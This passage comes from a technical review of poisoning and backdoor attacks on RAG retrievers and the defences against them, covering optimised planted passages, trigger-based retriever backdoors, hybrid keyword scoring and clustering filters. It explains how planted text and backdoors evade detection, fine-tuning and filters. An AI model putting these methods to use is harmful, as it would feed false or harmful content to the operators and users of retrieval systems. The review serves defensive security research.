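GASLITE succeeded more often with a fifth as many passages and a shorter list of results, but it targeted queries on one topic, which are easier to attack, and had twice as many tokens to adjust. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time on Qwen3-Embedding, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

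The older retrievers give a better idea of what a stronger attack can do. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran Zhong's version of HotFlip and GASLITE on Natural Questions with 100 passages each. The table shows the percentage of unseen queries with a planted passage in the top ten and the result of inserting the exact average vectors instead of text.

| Retriever | HotFlip | GASLITE | Exact average vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
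| MiniLM | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 3.9 | 73.1 | 73.5 |
| E5 | 8.1 | 45.4 | 85.1 |
| ANCE | 25.5 | 41.3 | 69.6 |

When tested only with HotFlip, fine-tuned Contriever appears nearly as safe as MiniLM, and ANCE appears the least safe of the four retrievers. But Contriever is less safe than ANCE against GASLITE, a stronger attack. Testing with a weak attack can therefore mislead an operator about which retriever is safer, as well as how safe each one is.

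Even an attack success rate of zero can be misleading. With GTR-T5 on broad MS MARCO queries, 100 HotFlip passages never reached the top ten, but GASLITE passages did for 3.4% of queries, and the exact average vectors did for 11.5%.

Details of the software matter too. HotFlip's success rate on fine-tuned Contriever was only 3.9% here but about 95% in the two Amsterdam studies. The fixed statement and the conversion of tokens to text probably account for much of the gap. Longer searches also help. *Reproducing HotFlip* found that success on fine-tuned Contriever generally kept rising beyond the usual 5,000 steps, up to a limit of 20,000.

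GTE's 0% could therefore mean that its embeddings leave no good position for a planted passage, or that HotFlip failed to find text that reaches one. Inserting exact average vectors would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues do not report doing this. White-box HotFlip sets an upper bound only on what the same attack achieves with less access to the model, though they describe it as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve.

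Attacks on complete RAG systems raise the same problem. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks lose much of their effect when the system splits documents into chunks and reranks the results with a cross-encoder. An attack that the researchers designed for these conditions did consistently better. An operator who had tested only the older attacks would have overestimated the pipeline's protection.

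### Stronger attacks since April 2026

In the 2026 comparison of eight retrievers, Li and colleagues tested the poisoned passages made for each model on all the others. In every pairing, fewer than 1% of queries returned one, which is reassuring for operators who keep their choice of model secret. The 2025 study had found the same for most pairs of older models. Its highest figure was 8.9%, for passages made for the fine-tuned version of Contriever and tested on the original.

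But an attacker doesn't have to reuse passages from another model if the target model is available as a paid service. *TROPT* (2026), which presents a general toolkit for optimising text, attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small without access to its weights. The attack used random search, which tries changes to the wording and keeps those that raise the similarity score. The attacker needs only the embeddings that the service returns.

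To attack OpenAI's embedding model without its weights, the attacker had 61 queries about Harry Potter and planted ten passages among the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. The researchers tested the passages on 62 other Harry Potter queries, then repeated the test on E5, using GASLITE and the model's weights. Both success rates were between 72% and 76%, a difference of only two or three queries, so keeping OpenAI's weights secret gave little protection in this test. But the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model was most vulnerable on Harry Potter, so attacks on other topics might succeed less often.

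*VerTox* (September 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write fluent documents instead of senseless text. Training rewarded the model for disturbing the ranking and for getting facts relevant to the query wrong, and penalised it for repeating the query. The model was trained against one dense retriever, but its documents also worked on other dense retrievers, including commercial ones, and on learned sparse models and cross-encoders. The method corrupts facts at random, so an attacker can't yet use it to spread a particular claim.

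The low transfer rates in the Amsterdam experiments therefore apply to senseless passages, not to fluent text on the right subject.

### Newer embeddings and BM25

All of these comparisons are between embedding models. Li and colleagues left BM25 out of their poisoning tests because it has no learned weights for HotFlip to use. Their results can still be compared with Zhong's earlier test, in which 50 passages optimised for BM25 were not retrieved for any of the Natural Questions queries.

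That test used the same corpus, number of passages and measure of success as the table of thirteen retrievers, where only GTE also scored zero. The other five large models ranged from 3.8% to 20.7%. On these figures, GTE, the best of the new embedding models, only equals BM25 against passages meant for thousands of different queries. Both zeros may be partly due to weak attacks.

The only direct comparison with BM25 on passages that copy the query used BGE-small, which is neither new nor large. Newer models have no obvious advantage against such passages, since copying worked better on the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model than on any of the nine older models that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested.

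Premise 5 is therefore right about only one kind of attack, and only on average. Large recent models return fewer senseless HotFlip passages than most older ones, but this improvement doesn't correlate with retrieval quality and hasn't made them more resistant than BM25. It also gives no reason to expect better resistance to false passages written in ordinary language.

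## Poisoning the training of the embedding model

A dense retriever learns from training pairs of queries and passages which texts to place close together. An attacker who controls some of those pairs can train it to place the attacker's passages close to any query that contains a certain feature, called the trigger. This hidden rule is a backdoor, and it stays in the model whatever corpus the operator uses it to search.

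This attack has no equivalent against BM25. BM25's word weights come from counts in the corpus, which an attacker can change only by changing the corpus. Its two constants apply to every word alike, so neither can encode a rule for a specific trigger. SPLADE and rerankers learn from training data, so they should share the risk in principle, but the experiments below tested the attack only on dense retrievers.

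### How training ties a trigger to a target

The attacker adds pairs to the contrastive training in which the query contains the trigger and the passage labelled as right is the one to promote, and leaves the other pairs alone. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, write the resulting loss as

*L* = *L*(clean) + λ × *L*(attack)

The first term is the usual loss on clean pairs, which keeps the model accurate. The second is a similar loss on the triggered pairs, weighted by λ. An attacker who only contributes data can't set λ, but the share of poisoned pairs has much the same effect.

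Suppose embeddings have length 1 and three entries, the first two for a text's subject and the third for the trigger. An ordinary query and its genuine answer lie at (1, 0, 0), and a planted passage on another subject lies at (0, 0.6, 0.8). The query has a cosine of 1 with the answer and 0 with the planted passage. Adding the trigger moves the query to about (0.5, 0, 0.87), which lowers its cosine with the answer to 0.5 and raises its cosine with the planted passage to 0.70, so the planted passage now ranks higher. Queries without the trigger have a zero in the third entry, so the model scores normally on a benchmark that doesn't contain the trigger. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, in which training can create a similar effect without an entry reserved for the trigger.

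In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to respond to several triggers in this way. Some were rare strings of letters that only the attacker would type, and others were everyday phrases that users could type without knowing their effect.

An attack can use a trigger without altering the model. The attack in *Phantom* (2024) plants a document that an unaltered retriever returns only when the query contains a chosen phrase, such as a celebrity's name. Because this is corpus poisoning, deleting the document ends the attack.

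### Grammatical errors as the trigger

Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, used grammatical errors, which users make by accident, as the trigger. They took 27 types of error from a collection of student essays and inserted them into both the question and its correct passage in 20% of a retriever's training pairs. Every question was still paired with its correct passage, so someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong. But the model learned to match ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages.

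The researchers then introduced errors into 10,000 passages in a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, to represent the attacker's texts. In their example, a question without errors about the height of the actor who plays Hagrid returns a passage about the Harry Potter films. When the question contains two errors, the top result is a badly written advertisement for a skirt.

The main experiments used DPR. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of error-free questions with a correct passage in the top ten. The last two columns give the percentage of questions for which the backdoored model put at least one of the attacker's passages in the top ten.

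| Test set | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Attacker's passage, error-free questions | Attacker's passage, questions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 74.9 | 74.3 | 0.9 | 26.1 |
| WebQuestions | 67.5 | 68.3 | 0.6 | 17.7 |
| CuratedTREC | 76.5 | 75.5 | 0.6 | 14.0 |
| TriviaQA | 75.4 | 76.1 | 1.4 | 54.0 |
| SQuAD | 42.6 | 42.5 | 2.2 | 60.9 |

An operator who compared the two models on ordinary questions would see their scores differ by one point or less, with each model sometimes ahead. But on TriviaQA and SQuAD, the poisoned model returned one of the attacker's passages for more than half of the questions with errors.

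The DPR results don't show how often a clean model would return ungrammatical passages for ungrammatical questions, but a smaller experiment with Contriever includes this control. The clean version put an attacker's passage in the top ten for 3.5% of questions with errors, and the backdoored version did so for 15.9%, so most of the effect comes from the backdoor. In this experiment, the backdoor also visibly hurt retrieval on error-free questions, lowering the share of relevant passages found in the top ten from 46.9% to 43.4%.

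Long and colleagues stress that the attacker's passages made up only 0.048% of the corpus, but that was 10,000 passages, a thousand times as many as the optimised attack on topic queries needed. An outsider would also find it hard to poison a fifth of the training data. For NVIDIA's 2026 embedding model, that would mean over 10 million samples. The experiments don't show whether an attack on such a large training set would need the same percentage or only a similar number of examples. The attack is more realistic for someone who publishes a complete training set or a finished model.

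#### Why hard negatives made it worse

The attack's success also depended on which wrong passages were used in training. In the main experiments, each question came with 127 wrong passages from the same batch and 128 hard negatives selected by BM25. With only the hard negatives, the success rate on WebQuestions rose from 17.7% to 66.0%. With only the passages from the batch, it fell to 5.1%.

A batch usually contains other poisoned passages, which count as wrong for the current question, so the model learns that errors alone don't make a passage right. The hard negatives were mostly free of errors, so errors became a reliable sign of the right passage. The researchers tested this explanation by removing poisoned passages from the negatives in a smaller mixed setting, and success rose from 15.9% to 57.0%. A technique that improves ordinary search can therefore also strengthen a backdoor. However,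 the backdoor was less well hidden in the model trained only on hard negatives, which also returned the attacker's passages for 19.5% of error-free questions.

The attacker's text did not have to resemble Wikipedia. In a reduced corpus, film reviews with added errors reached the top 25 for 14.5% of questions with errors, compared with 11.8% for altered Wikipedia passages. The backdoor thus gives an attacker another way to get a passage retrieved when it isn't about the query, and the text stays readable.

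### Topics and ordinary words as triggers

The trigger can also be a whole topic. Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, supplied a victim with training data that paired questions about Alzheimer's disease, or about nutrition, with a single planted document. The victim used the data to fine-tune GTE-large, an open embedding model. For comparison, the researchers left the model unchanged and planted a small set of on-topic passages written with ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of questions on the target topic for which a planted document ranked first, then the percentage for which one ranked in the top ten.

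| Topic and collection | Corpus poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, NFCorpus | 63 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
| Alzheimer's disease, HotpotQA | 17 / 78 | 99 / 99 |
| Nutrition, NFCorpus | 14 / 37 | 97 / 97 |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 6 / 33 | 98 / 100 |

The backdoor worked about as well for the broad topic, nutrition, as for the narrow one, whereas corpus poisoning did much worse on nutrition. The comparison somewhat favours the backdoor, because the planted passages weren't optimised for the retriever. However, even GASLITE's optimised passages rarely came close to the backdoor's success rates on topic queries.

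Fine-tuning with the poisoned data also improved retrieval on ordinary questions, as the victim wanted. On NFCorpus, clean data raised the share of first-ranked documents that were relevant from 48% to 52%, and poisoned data raised it to 51% or 52%, depending on the topic.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (*DisarmRAG*, 2025) edited a retriever's weights directly so that it returned planted instructions for chosen queries. The edit changed the retriever's results on BEIR by less than 1%. Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (*Your RAG is Unfair*) designed a backdoor attack to elicit social bias rather than a false fact.

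#### A backdoor that needs no planted text

All of these attackers had to get text into the corpus. Xu, Hua and Xiao studied an attack without that requirement, in which a victim downloads a backdoored retriever and uses it to search a corpus that the attacker can't change. They also tested the attack in agentic search, where a language model reads the results, writes a new query and decides when to stop, so the attacker doesn't control the later queries either.

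They trained E5 and Contriever on 27,500 clean examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones. In one version, the word "author" in the question made the retriever favour an existing article about Pavia Cathedral. When the question contained that word, the article was among the top three results in every search round for at least 99.8% of questions. On HotpotQA with E5, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, fell from 57 to 28.

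Without the trigger, the poisoned retrievers returned the article for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions, though the original retrievers never did. Some of these questions may have contained the word "author". Another version, which favoured irrelevant passages in general, lowered F1 by 14 to 35 points on 90 unaltered questions that contained "author". A third version favoured passages that kept the language model searching. At its strongest setting, it increased the number of searches by 78% to 88% and still made the answers worse.

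An attacker without access to the corpus can't add new claims to it, but can hide good evidence, waste the operator's money or promote a document that is already there. The experiments used training examples built with knowledge of the corpus, so they show what happens with public collections such as Wikipedia, but not how well the attack would work on private documents that the attacker has never seen.

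### Detecting and removing a backdoor

Xu, Hua and Xiao tested seven existing detection methods on their backdoored retrievers. Two look for triggered queries that form an unusual group among the embeddings, two try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, and three alter a query and measure how much the output changes. They scored each method from 0 to 50 by how far its ability to tell triggered queries from clean ones differed from guessing. Against the backdoor that hides evidence, five methods scored between 38 and 47, and the other two scored 11 and 21.

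These scores probably overstate what an operator could achieve. They count a difference in either direction, so a method that rated clean queries as more suspicious than triggered ones would also score well. The tests also included triggered queries, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger has to wait for users to type it. The study also reports that extra processing by the attacker weakened most of the signals while the backdoor kept working.

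Removing the backdoor was harder than detecting it. The researchers trained a backdoored E5 for five more epochs, or passes through the data, on 27,500 clean examples. Its F1 score on HotpotQA questions containing the trigger was 25.6 before this training and 25.5 afterwards. When they deleted the 30% of weights closest to zero and then retrained the model, the score was still 25.5, compared with about 54 on clean questions. These tests covered one retriever and one trigger word, but they give reason to doubt that fine-tuning a downloaded model on one's own data makes it safe.

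Other detection methods come from neighbouring fields. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for BERT sentiment classifiers. In backdoored models, some parts of the attention mechanism consistently focus on the trigger words and override the context. *BackFlush* (2026) relies on the observation that a large language model with one backdoor learns a second one faster than a clean model. The test requires a clean model for comparison, which an operator might have if the suspect model is an altered version of a well-known one.

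The closest match is *Assimilation Matters* (2025), because it examines encoders that produce embeddings of images and text. Its method searches for a vector that acts like a trigger when inserted into many prompts. The paper also considers similar features that occur naturally in clean models and that a detector could mistake for tampering. A dense retriever returns a ranking instead of a label or a sentence, so each of these methods would need testing on retrievers before an operator could rely on it.

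### Access to the model and access to the corpus

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, calls the corpus a particularly exposed attack surface. An attacker may only need to edit a public page to plant a passage, whereas a backdoor requires the operator to accept training data or a model from the attacker.

| Attack | Influence on the model | Text added to the corpus |
|---|---|---|
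| PoisonedRAG, black-box version | None | Five passages per question |
| Grammatical errors (Long and colleagues) | 20% of the training pairs | 10,000 passages |
| Topic backdoor (Clop and Teglia) | The data for fine-tuning | One document |
| Backdoor in agentic search (Xu, Hua and Xiao) | The finished model | None |

Zhang's group considered attacks on the retriever unrealistic when the model comes from a trusted supplier. Xu, Hua and Xiao reply in effect that some corpora are harder to reach than the model. An outsider can't insert text into a curated set of scientific papers or official manuals, but people often reuse public models because training one is expensive. Dai and colleagues likewise note that unverified retrievers from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model, are widely used. Each argument holds for some operators. A company that searches the open web with a model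 downloaded from its original developer is at greater risk from planted pages, while one that searches its own manuals with a stranger's fine-tuned model is at greater risk from a backdoor.

A backdoor can also spread further than a passage planted in one company's files, which affects only the systems that search those files. A backdoored model affects every operator who downloads it and whose queries contain the trigger. If the attack also needs planted text, as the first three in the table do, the damage is limited to corpora that contain this text, though a public source such as Wikipedia could supply it to many of them at once. To remove the backdoor, each operator has to replace the model and recompute the embeddings for the whole corpus, because embeddings from different models are not comparable.

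Developers also build new models from existing ones, as Perplexity and Jina AI did with Qwen3. *Patronus* (2025) deals with backdoors that carry over from a pre-trained language model to later models. The retriever experiments described here put the backdoor directly into the retriever, so they don't show whether a backdoor hidden in a general language model would survive the model's conversion into an embedding model.

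The evidence for backdoored retrievers comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Xu, Hua and Xiao call the supply of public retrievers "already exploitable in practice", but that doesn't mean anyone has exploited it. Corpus poisoning is better documented in real products, with cases including EchoLeak and the false web page about hot dogs. A lack of reported backdoors would be weak evidence that none exist, because a backdoored model can score normally on the accuracy tests that operators run.

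## Combining keyword and embedding retrieval, and other defences

A senseless passage optimised for an embedding model usually scores poorly under BM25, especially if it targets many queries at once. Hybrid retrieval ranks passages on both scores, so a planted passage has to do reasonably well on each. Operators can also filter the results before the language model reads them, or change how the model reads them.

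### How a hybrid retriever scores a passage

BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, whereas cosine similarity never exceeds 1, so simply adding the two would let BM25 decide most rankings. A hybrid retriever therefore rescales both scores for every query, giving the lowest-scoring candidate 0 and the highest 1. It then calculates

score(*q*, *p*) = α × *v*(*q*, *p*) + (1 − α) × *b*(*q*, *p*)

where *v* is the rescaled embedding similarity and *b* is the rescaled BM25 score. The operator chooses α. At 1 the system uses embeddings alone, and at 0 it uses BM25 alone.

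| Passage | Embedding score | Keyword score | Hybrid score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, optimised for embeddings only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Genuine | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Planted, with the query's words added | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 |

The genuine passage easily beats the one optimised only for embeddings, which would win only if α were above about 0.81. But an attacker who also includes the query's words might raise the planted passage's keyword score from 0.05 to 0.90. It would then beat the genuine passage on both measures, and so rank higher at any α.

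The rescaling can also help the attacker. In the Elmsworth clock tower example, the false passage with the copied question scored 41.61 under BM25, and an ordinary genuine chunk scored 23.03. If that chunk was the best keyword match before the attack, its rescaled score was 1. Adding the false passage to the corpus lowers that to 0.55, assuming the lowest candidate scores 0.

Some hybrids combine ranks instead of scores. Reciprocal rank fusion typically gives a passage 1/(60 + its rank) for each list it appears in and adds the results. A planted passage that ranks first by embedding but is missing from the keyword list gets 0.016, which is less than the 0.025 for a genuine passage that ranks twentieth in both lists. A planted passage that ranks first in both lists gets 0.033, the highest possible total.

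### Fifty attacks on a hybrid retriever

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), a March 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, tests the weighted formula on 67,941 questions and answers about computer security from the website Stack Exchange, using an embedding model from OpenAI. Each attack planted two documents. The "trigger" contained harmful instructions, such as how to disable a login check. The "sleeper" was mostly legitimate text, with phrases that brought its embedding closer to the trigger's. An algorithm related to HotFlip then adjusted the wording of both.

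Thornton's main measure is how often both documents appeared in the top five results. A stricter measure, overall success, also requires stealth, meaning the planted documents appear for fewer than 30% of a set of harmless queries. The table gives both measures, with hybrid results for α values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

| Attack and retriever | Documents searched | Both planted documents retrieved | Both retrieved, with stealth |
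|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for embeddings, embeddings alone | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Optimised for embeddings, hybrid | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised for both scores, hybrid | 2,000 | 100% | 20% to 44% |
| Wikipedia text, embeddings alone | 2,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Wikipedia text, hybrid | 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

The drop from 38% to 0% is the main result, and with 50 attacks it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It fits the worked example, since the attack improved the embedding score without targeting the keyword score.

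But counting an attack as successful only when both documents appear may make the hybrid look stronger than it is. With embeddings alone, at least one of the two appeared in 72% of attacks, and the study doesn't give this figure for the hybrid. The trigger alone could be enough to cause harm, because it contains the harmful instructions. Thornton found that the sleeper alone produced no harmful output from five language models, but did not test the trigger alone.

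The attack was also fairly weak. It made at most 100 changes per document and tried five replacement words for each, far fewer than in Zhong's attack. Even without BM25, it got both documents into the results less than half the time.

#### When the attack targets both scores

Thornton then optimised the documents jointly for embedding similarity and overlap with the query's words. Both documents reached the top five in all 25 trials at every value of α. Thornton nevertheless concludes that hybrid retrieval "significantly raises the attack bar", based on comparing the 38% for embeddings alone with the 20% to 44% for the joint attack.

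The 38% counts every case in which both documents were retrieved, while the 20% to 44% counts only the stealthy ones. By the stricter measure, the attack on embeddings alone succeeded in 6% of cases. The joint attack on the hybrid therefore succeeded more often than the original attack on embeddings alone by either measure.

That doesn't mean adding BM25 made the system less safe. Thornton tested the joint attack on only 2,000 documents, and the original corpus was 34 times larger, so the planted documents had far less competition. Thornton did not report how the original attack performed on the same sample. The experiment shows that an attacker can make documents score well on both measures at once, but not how much harder this is than scoring well on one.

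Stealth also matters more to some attackers than to others. An attacker who wants to hide harmful instructions from administrators may need it, while one who wants to spread a false claim may be happy for the claim to appear in answers to other questions too.

Thornton reports 0% attack success on Wikipedia, but that figure depends on how success is measured. Both planted documents were retrieved in every trial, whether the system used embeddings alone or combined them with BM25. The attacks failed only the stealth test, because the documents also appeared for nearly all the harmless queries. The sample of 2,000 Wikipedia documents probably contains little about bypassing security systems, so almost nothing competed with the planted text.

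#### How much weight to give BM25

Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or less, which gives BM25 at least half the weight, but the results don't support this advice. All three tested settings blocked the original attack completely. Against the joint attack, stealthy successes rose from 5 out of 25 at α = 0.7 to 9 at 0.5 and 11 at 0.3, so more BM25 weight seemed to help the attacker, though the numbers are too small to establish a trend. The study also did not measure how the settings affect ordinary search quality.

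Thornton added keywords to documents made for the original attack, in amounts from 1% to 15% of the text, and never got both into the results. This is hard to reconcile with the joint attack, which included all the query's words and always succeeded. The size of the corpus may explain part of the difference. The choice of keywords may also have contributed, because some came from the general subject or from random documents instead of the query.

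### Copied questions and rerankers

An attacker can score well on both keyword and embedding retrieval without a joint optimisation algorithm. Black-box PoisonedRAG copies the question into the planted document, which supplies the keywords and usually brings the document's embedding close to the query's. Sung and colleagues found that copied queries defeated both BM25 and a small dense retriever on scientific abstracts. Averaging the two scores is unlikely to keep out a planted document that scores highly on both.

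Their test of partial copying, in which four of the query's words were usually enough for the attack to succeed, used a hybrid of BM25 and an older method of comparing meaning. The collection was small, but the result is independent evidence that combining keyword and meaning scores can fail against very simple attacks.

Hybrid retrieval is therefore useful mainly against attackers who optimise for embeddings and neglect keyword matching. A passage that scores well on both measures can still be retrieved, even if its claim is false or makes no sense.

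A cross-encoder reranker is more likely to detect a senseless passage because it processes the query and the passage together. But the attack designed for reranking in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* and the fluent documents from *VerTox* show that attackers can adapt to this defence too.

False statements are harder for a reranker to catch, because developers train rerankers to prefer passages that answer the question, and a passage with a false answer still does that. In the tests with one changed fact, rerankers usually did little better than chance.

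### Seven defences under the same attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences that work with an ordinary dense retriever. The table shows their results on Natural Questions for black-box PoisonedRAG and for the simpler attack that copies the question and then adds an instruction to give a false answer. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer, and the second is the percentage it answered correctly. Without any attack or defence, it answered 82% correctly.

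| Defence | What it relies on | PoisonedRAG | Copied question and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62 / 27 | 94 / 2 |
| Paraphrasing | A reworded query | 62 / 25 | 93 / 1 |
| Vector-length filter | The length of the embedding | 61 / 27 | 94 / 3 |
| Perplexity filter | How predictable the words are | 60 / 27 | 94 / 3 |
| AstuteRAG | The language model's own knowledge | 58 / 39 | 42 / 42 |
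| InstructRAG | The language model's own knowledge | 57 / 39 | 41 / 54 |
| RobustRAG | Agreement between separate answers | 31 / 43 | 28 / 39 |
| TrustRAG | Clusters of similar passages, then the model's own knowledge | 5 / 68 | 3 / 72 |

The defences near the top of the table, which reword the query or check passages one at a time, had almost no effect. Those at the bottom worked much better, though TrustRAG had a serious drawback.

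### Checking one passage at a time

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* words,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | earlier words) ]

A passage's perplexity is 20 if the language model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, and 1,000 if each probability is 1 in 1,000. A perplexity filter removes passages above a chosen threshold, which should catch jumbled text.

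PoisonedRAG's passages consist of a question and a few sentences of ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter has little to catch. The filter worked better against one attack that plants an optimised string of tokens to make the system refuse to answer. It lowered that attack's success from 100% to 57% on HotpotQA and to 40% on MS MARCO, but made no difference on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues think that a reliable threshold is hard to set because a large corpus already contains many kinds of text. Attackers can also limit perplexity while they optimise. Thornton kept it below 100, while technical documentation is typically between 50 and 80.

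Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, try to make the test more sensitive by splitting each passage in two. A passage that joins two differently written pieces may have a normal average perplexity but a large difference between its parts. Their filter removes a passage if this difference is unusual or if either part has very high perplexity. It sets the thresholds from a random sample of the corpus, for example to exclude the most extreme 2.5% at either end.

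The same method also removes passages whose embeddings are suspiciously close to the query's. This closeness is the attacker's main advantage, but good answers are close to the query too. In a corpus of 2.7 million passages, the closest 2.5% is about 67,000 passages, and a retriever's top results all come from that group. A threshold based on random passages, as the paper describes, would therefore remove genuine answers along with false ones. The operator would have to base it on passages known to answer questions, and even then the filter could flag a page of frequently asked questions as an attack.

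Cheng and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy will stay above a minimum. The proof assumes that a retrieved text is as likely to be planted as a text picked at random from the database. In PoisonedRAG, planted texts were a tiny share of the corpus but made up nearly all the retrieved texts, so the proof doesn't apply to attacks of this kind.

The vector-length filter, which removes passages with unusually long embeddings, changed the result by only one percentage point. This is unsurprising because PoisonedRAG's plain passages don't rely on long vectors.

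#### Watching when a document appears

A filter can also use a document's retrieval history instead of its text. Thornton calculated the share of each document's retrievals that came from sensitive queries. A planted document that is retrieved only when someone asks how to bypass a login scores close to 1.

With a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, this method found two-thirds of the planted documents in the Wikipedia collection but only one-sixth in the security collection. This is probably because genuine guides to login security, like the planted documents, appear mostly for sensitive queries. A filter that looked for rare words had a similar problem, because words such as "injection" and "bypass" are rare in an encyclopedia but common on a security forum. The first method also requires the operator to decide which queries are sensitive, so it is less suited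 to detecting false answers about ordinary subjects.

### Letting the language model judge

InstructRAG has the language model explain how the retrieved passages support its answer, and answer from its own knowledge if the passages seem useless or harmful. AstuteRAG has the model write down its own knowledge about the question, then merge this with the passages before answering.

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG both worked well against passages designed to make the system refuse to answer. In one such attack, they reduced the refusal rate on Natural Questions from 87% to 0% and 1%, respectively. Neither helped much against plausible false statements, and the attacker's answer still appeared for more than half of the questions.

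The choice of language model also matters more against some attacks than others. Zhang and colleagues gave the same poisoned results to ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed planted instructions for 65% of questions, compared with 83% to 94% for the others. But against PoisonedRAG's false statements, it gave the attacker's answer for 56%, about the same as GPT-4o's 54%. Those models are now more than a year old, but differences between models remain large. In Thornton's newer test of 15 security attacks, GPT-5.3 produced usable harmful instructions in seven and Llama 4 in fourteen.

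What a model learned in training is least useful where people most need retrieval. Its training data may include who runs OpenAI, but it can't include a company's unpublished travel policy.

### Trusting agreement or suspecting it

RobustRAG has the language model answer the question once for each retrieved passage. It then ranks the keywords in these answers and bases the final answer on the top-ranked ones. If four genuine passages support one answer and a planted passage supports another, the final answer should match the genuine passages.

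This reasoning doesn't explain the result on the original Natural Questions corpus, because planted passages filled nearly all five places there. A simple count should have favoured the attacker, yet the attacker's answer appeared half as often with the defence as without it. Perhaps some false passages were less convincing when the model read them alone. The system also gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's for about a quarter of questions.

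RobustRAG works better when enough correct passages are present. With five correct passages per question added to Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of the attack that mentions both the correct answer and the false one from 50% to 8%, and raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 72%.

TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by embedding similarity and removes groups that look planted, since an attacker's passages often resemble one another. The language model then answers from the remaining passages and its own knowledge.

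#### What TrustRAG removes

TrustRAG's 5% is the best result in the table, but Zhang and colleagues found from its logs that it often deleted every retrieved passage, even when all were genuine. The next table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly under black-box PoisonedRAG, first without a defence and then with TrustRAG.

| Dataset | Original corpus | Five correct passages added per question | Thirty correct passages added per question |
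|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 27 / 68 | 65 / 71 | 89 / 73 |
| HotpotQA | 13 / 60 | 64 / 57 | 88 / 59 |
| MS MARCO | 6 / 77 | 34 / 79 | 68 / 76 |
| BoolQ | 20 / 79 | 49 / 79 | 84 / 81 |
| SQuAD | 8 / 49 | 52 / 53 | 89 / 53 |

With TrustRAG, accuracy barely changed as the researchers added correct passages. On SQuAD, it rose from 49% to 53%, while the undefended system's accuracy rose from 8% to 89%. TrustRAG most likely changed so little because it often left the model to answer from memory, so the contents of the corpus mattered little. On four of the five datasets, the undefended system did better once the corpus held thirty correct passages per question, even with the planted passages still there.

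Most questions in these datasets are about public facts that a language model may have learned in training. With private documents, a defence that discards all the evidence could block the attack but leave the system unable to answer.

The added passages may also have hurt TrustRAG's performance because they resembled one another, and a filter that treats similar passages as suspicious may delete them.

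#### A more selective filter

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, try to remove only the planted group. Their system retrieves ten passages instead of five and first deletes near-duplicates, keeping the higher-ranked copy. It then groups the rest by embedding similarity, with a cut-off that depends on how closely the passages for that query lie together. Each group of three or more gets a suspicion score:

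suspicion = relevance to the query × log(size + 1) / average distance from the group's centre

Suppose five planted passages have a relevance of 0.9 and an average distance of 0.3, while three genuine ones have values of 0.8 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, their scores are 5.4 and 2.2, so the system deletes the planted group. Without the planted passages, the genuine group would have the highest score and the system would delete it instead. The system doesn't require a minimum score for deletion, only a minimum group size and a limit on how loosely passages may group together.

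The idea relies on planted passages being closer to one another than to the genuine ones, which was true in 896 of 900 test cases. With five planted passages among ten candidates and GPT-4o writing the answers, black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 30% to 8% on HotpotQA, from 40% to 0% on Natural Questions and from 23% to 2% on MS MARCO.

GuardRAG also did far better than the other defences in the study, but some of those comparisons look odd. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o, InstructRAG gave the attacker's answer to 27% of questions with three planted passages and 87% with five, while the undefended system gave it to about 30% in both cases. Zhang and colleagues found InstructRAG mildly helpful, so the newer study may have set it up incorrectly.

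Retrieving extra passages helped mainly when combined with filtering, because they provided evidence to use once the planted passages were removed. With three planted passages and the older language model Llama-2-13B, retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered the attacker's success rate only from 76% to 74%. Filtering five passages lowered it to 8%, but few genuine passages remained and only 60% of answers were correct. Filtering ten lowered the attacker's success rate to 3%, and 86% of answers were correct.

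Attackers who know how a filter works can often adapt to it. Splitting five planted passages into two groups with different content made little difference to GuardRAG, which still held the attacker's success to 6%. When the attacker could test passages against the defence and choose the least similar ones, correct answers fell to 64% and the attacker's success rose to 23%, still well below the 77% without a defence.

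Genuine passages that agree with each other are a more basic problem. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages to a corpus with no planted text, GuardRAG deleted 36% of the genuine passages and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Exact copies didn't cause this harm, because GuardRAG's first step removed them. News agencies, textbooks and official guidance often make the same point in different words, so this situation is common.

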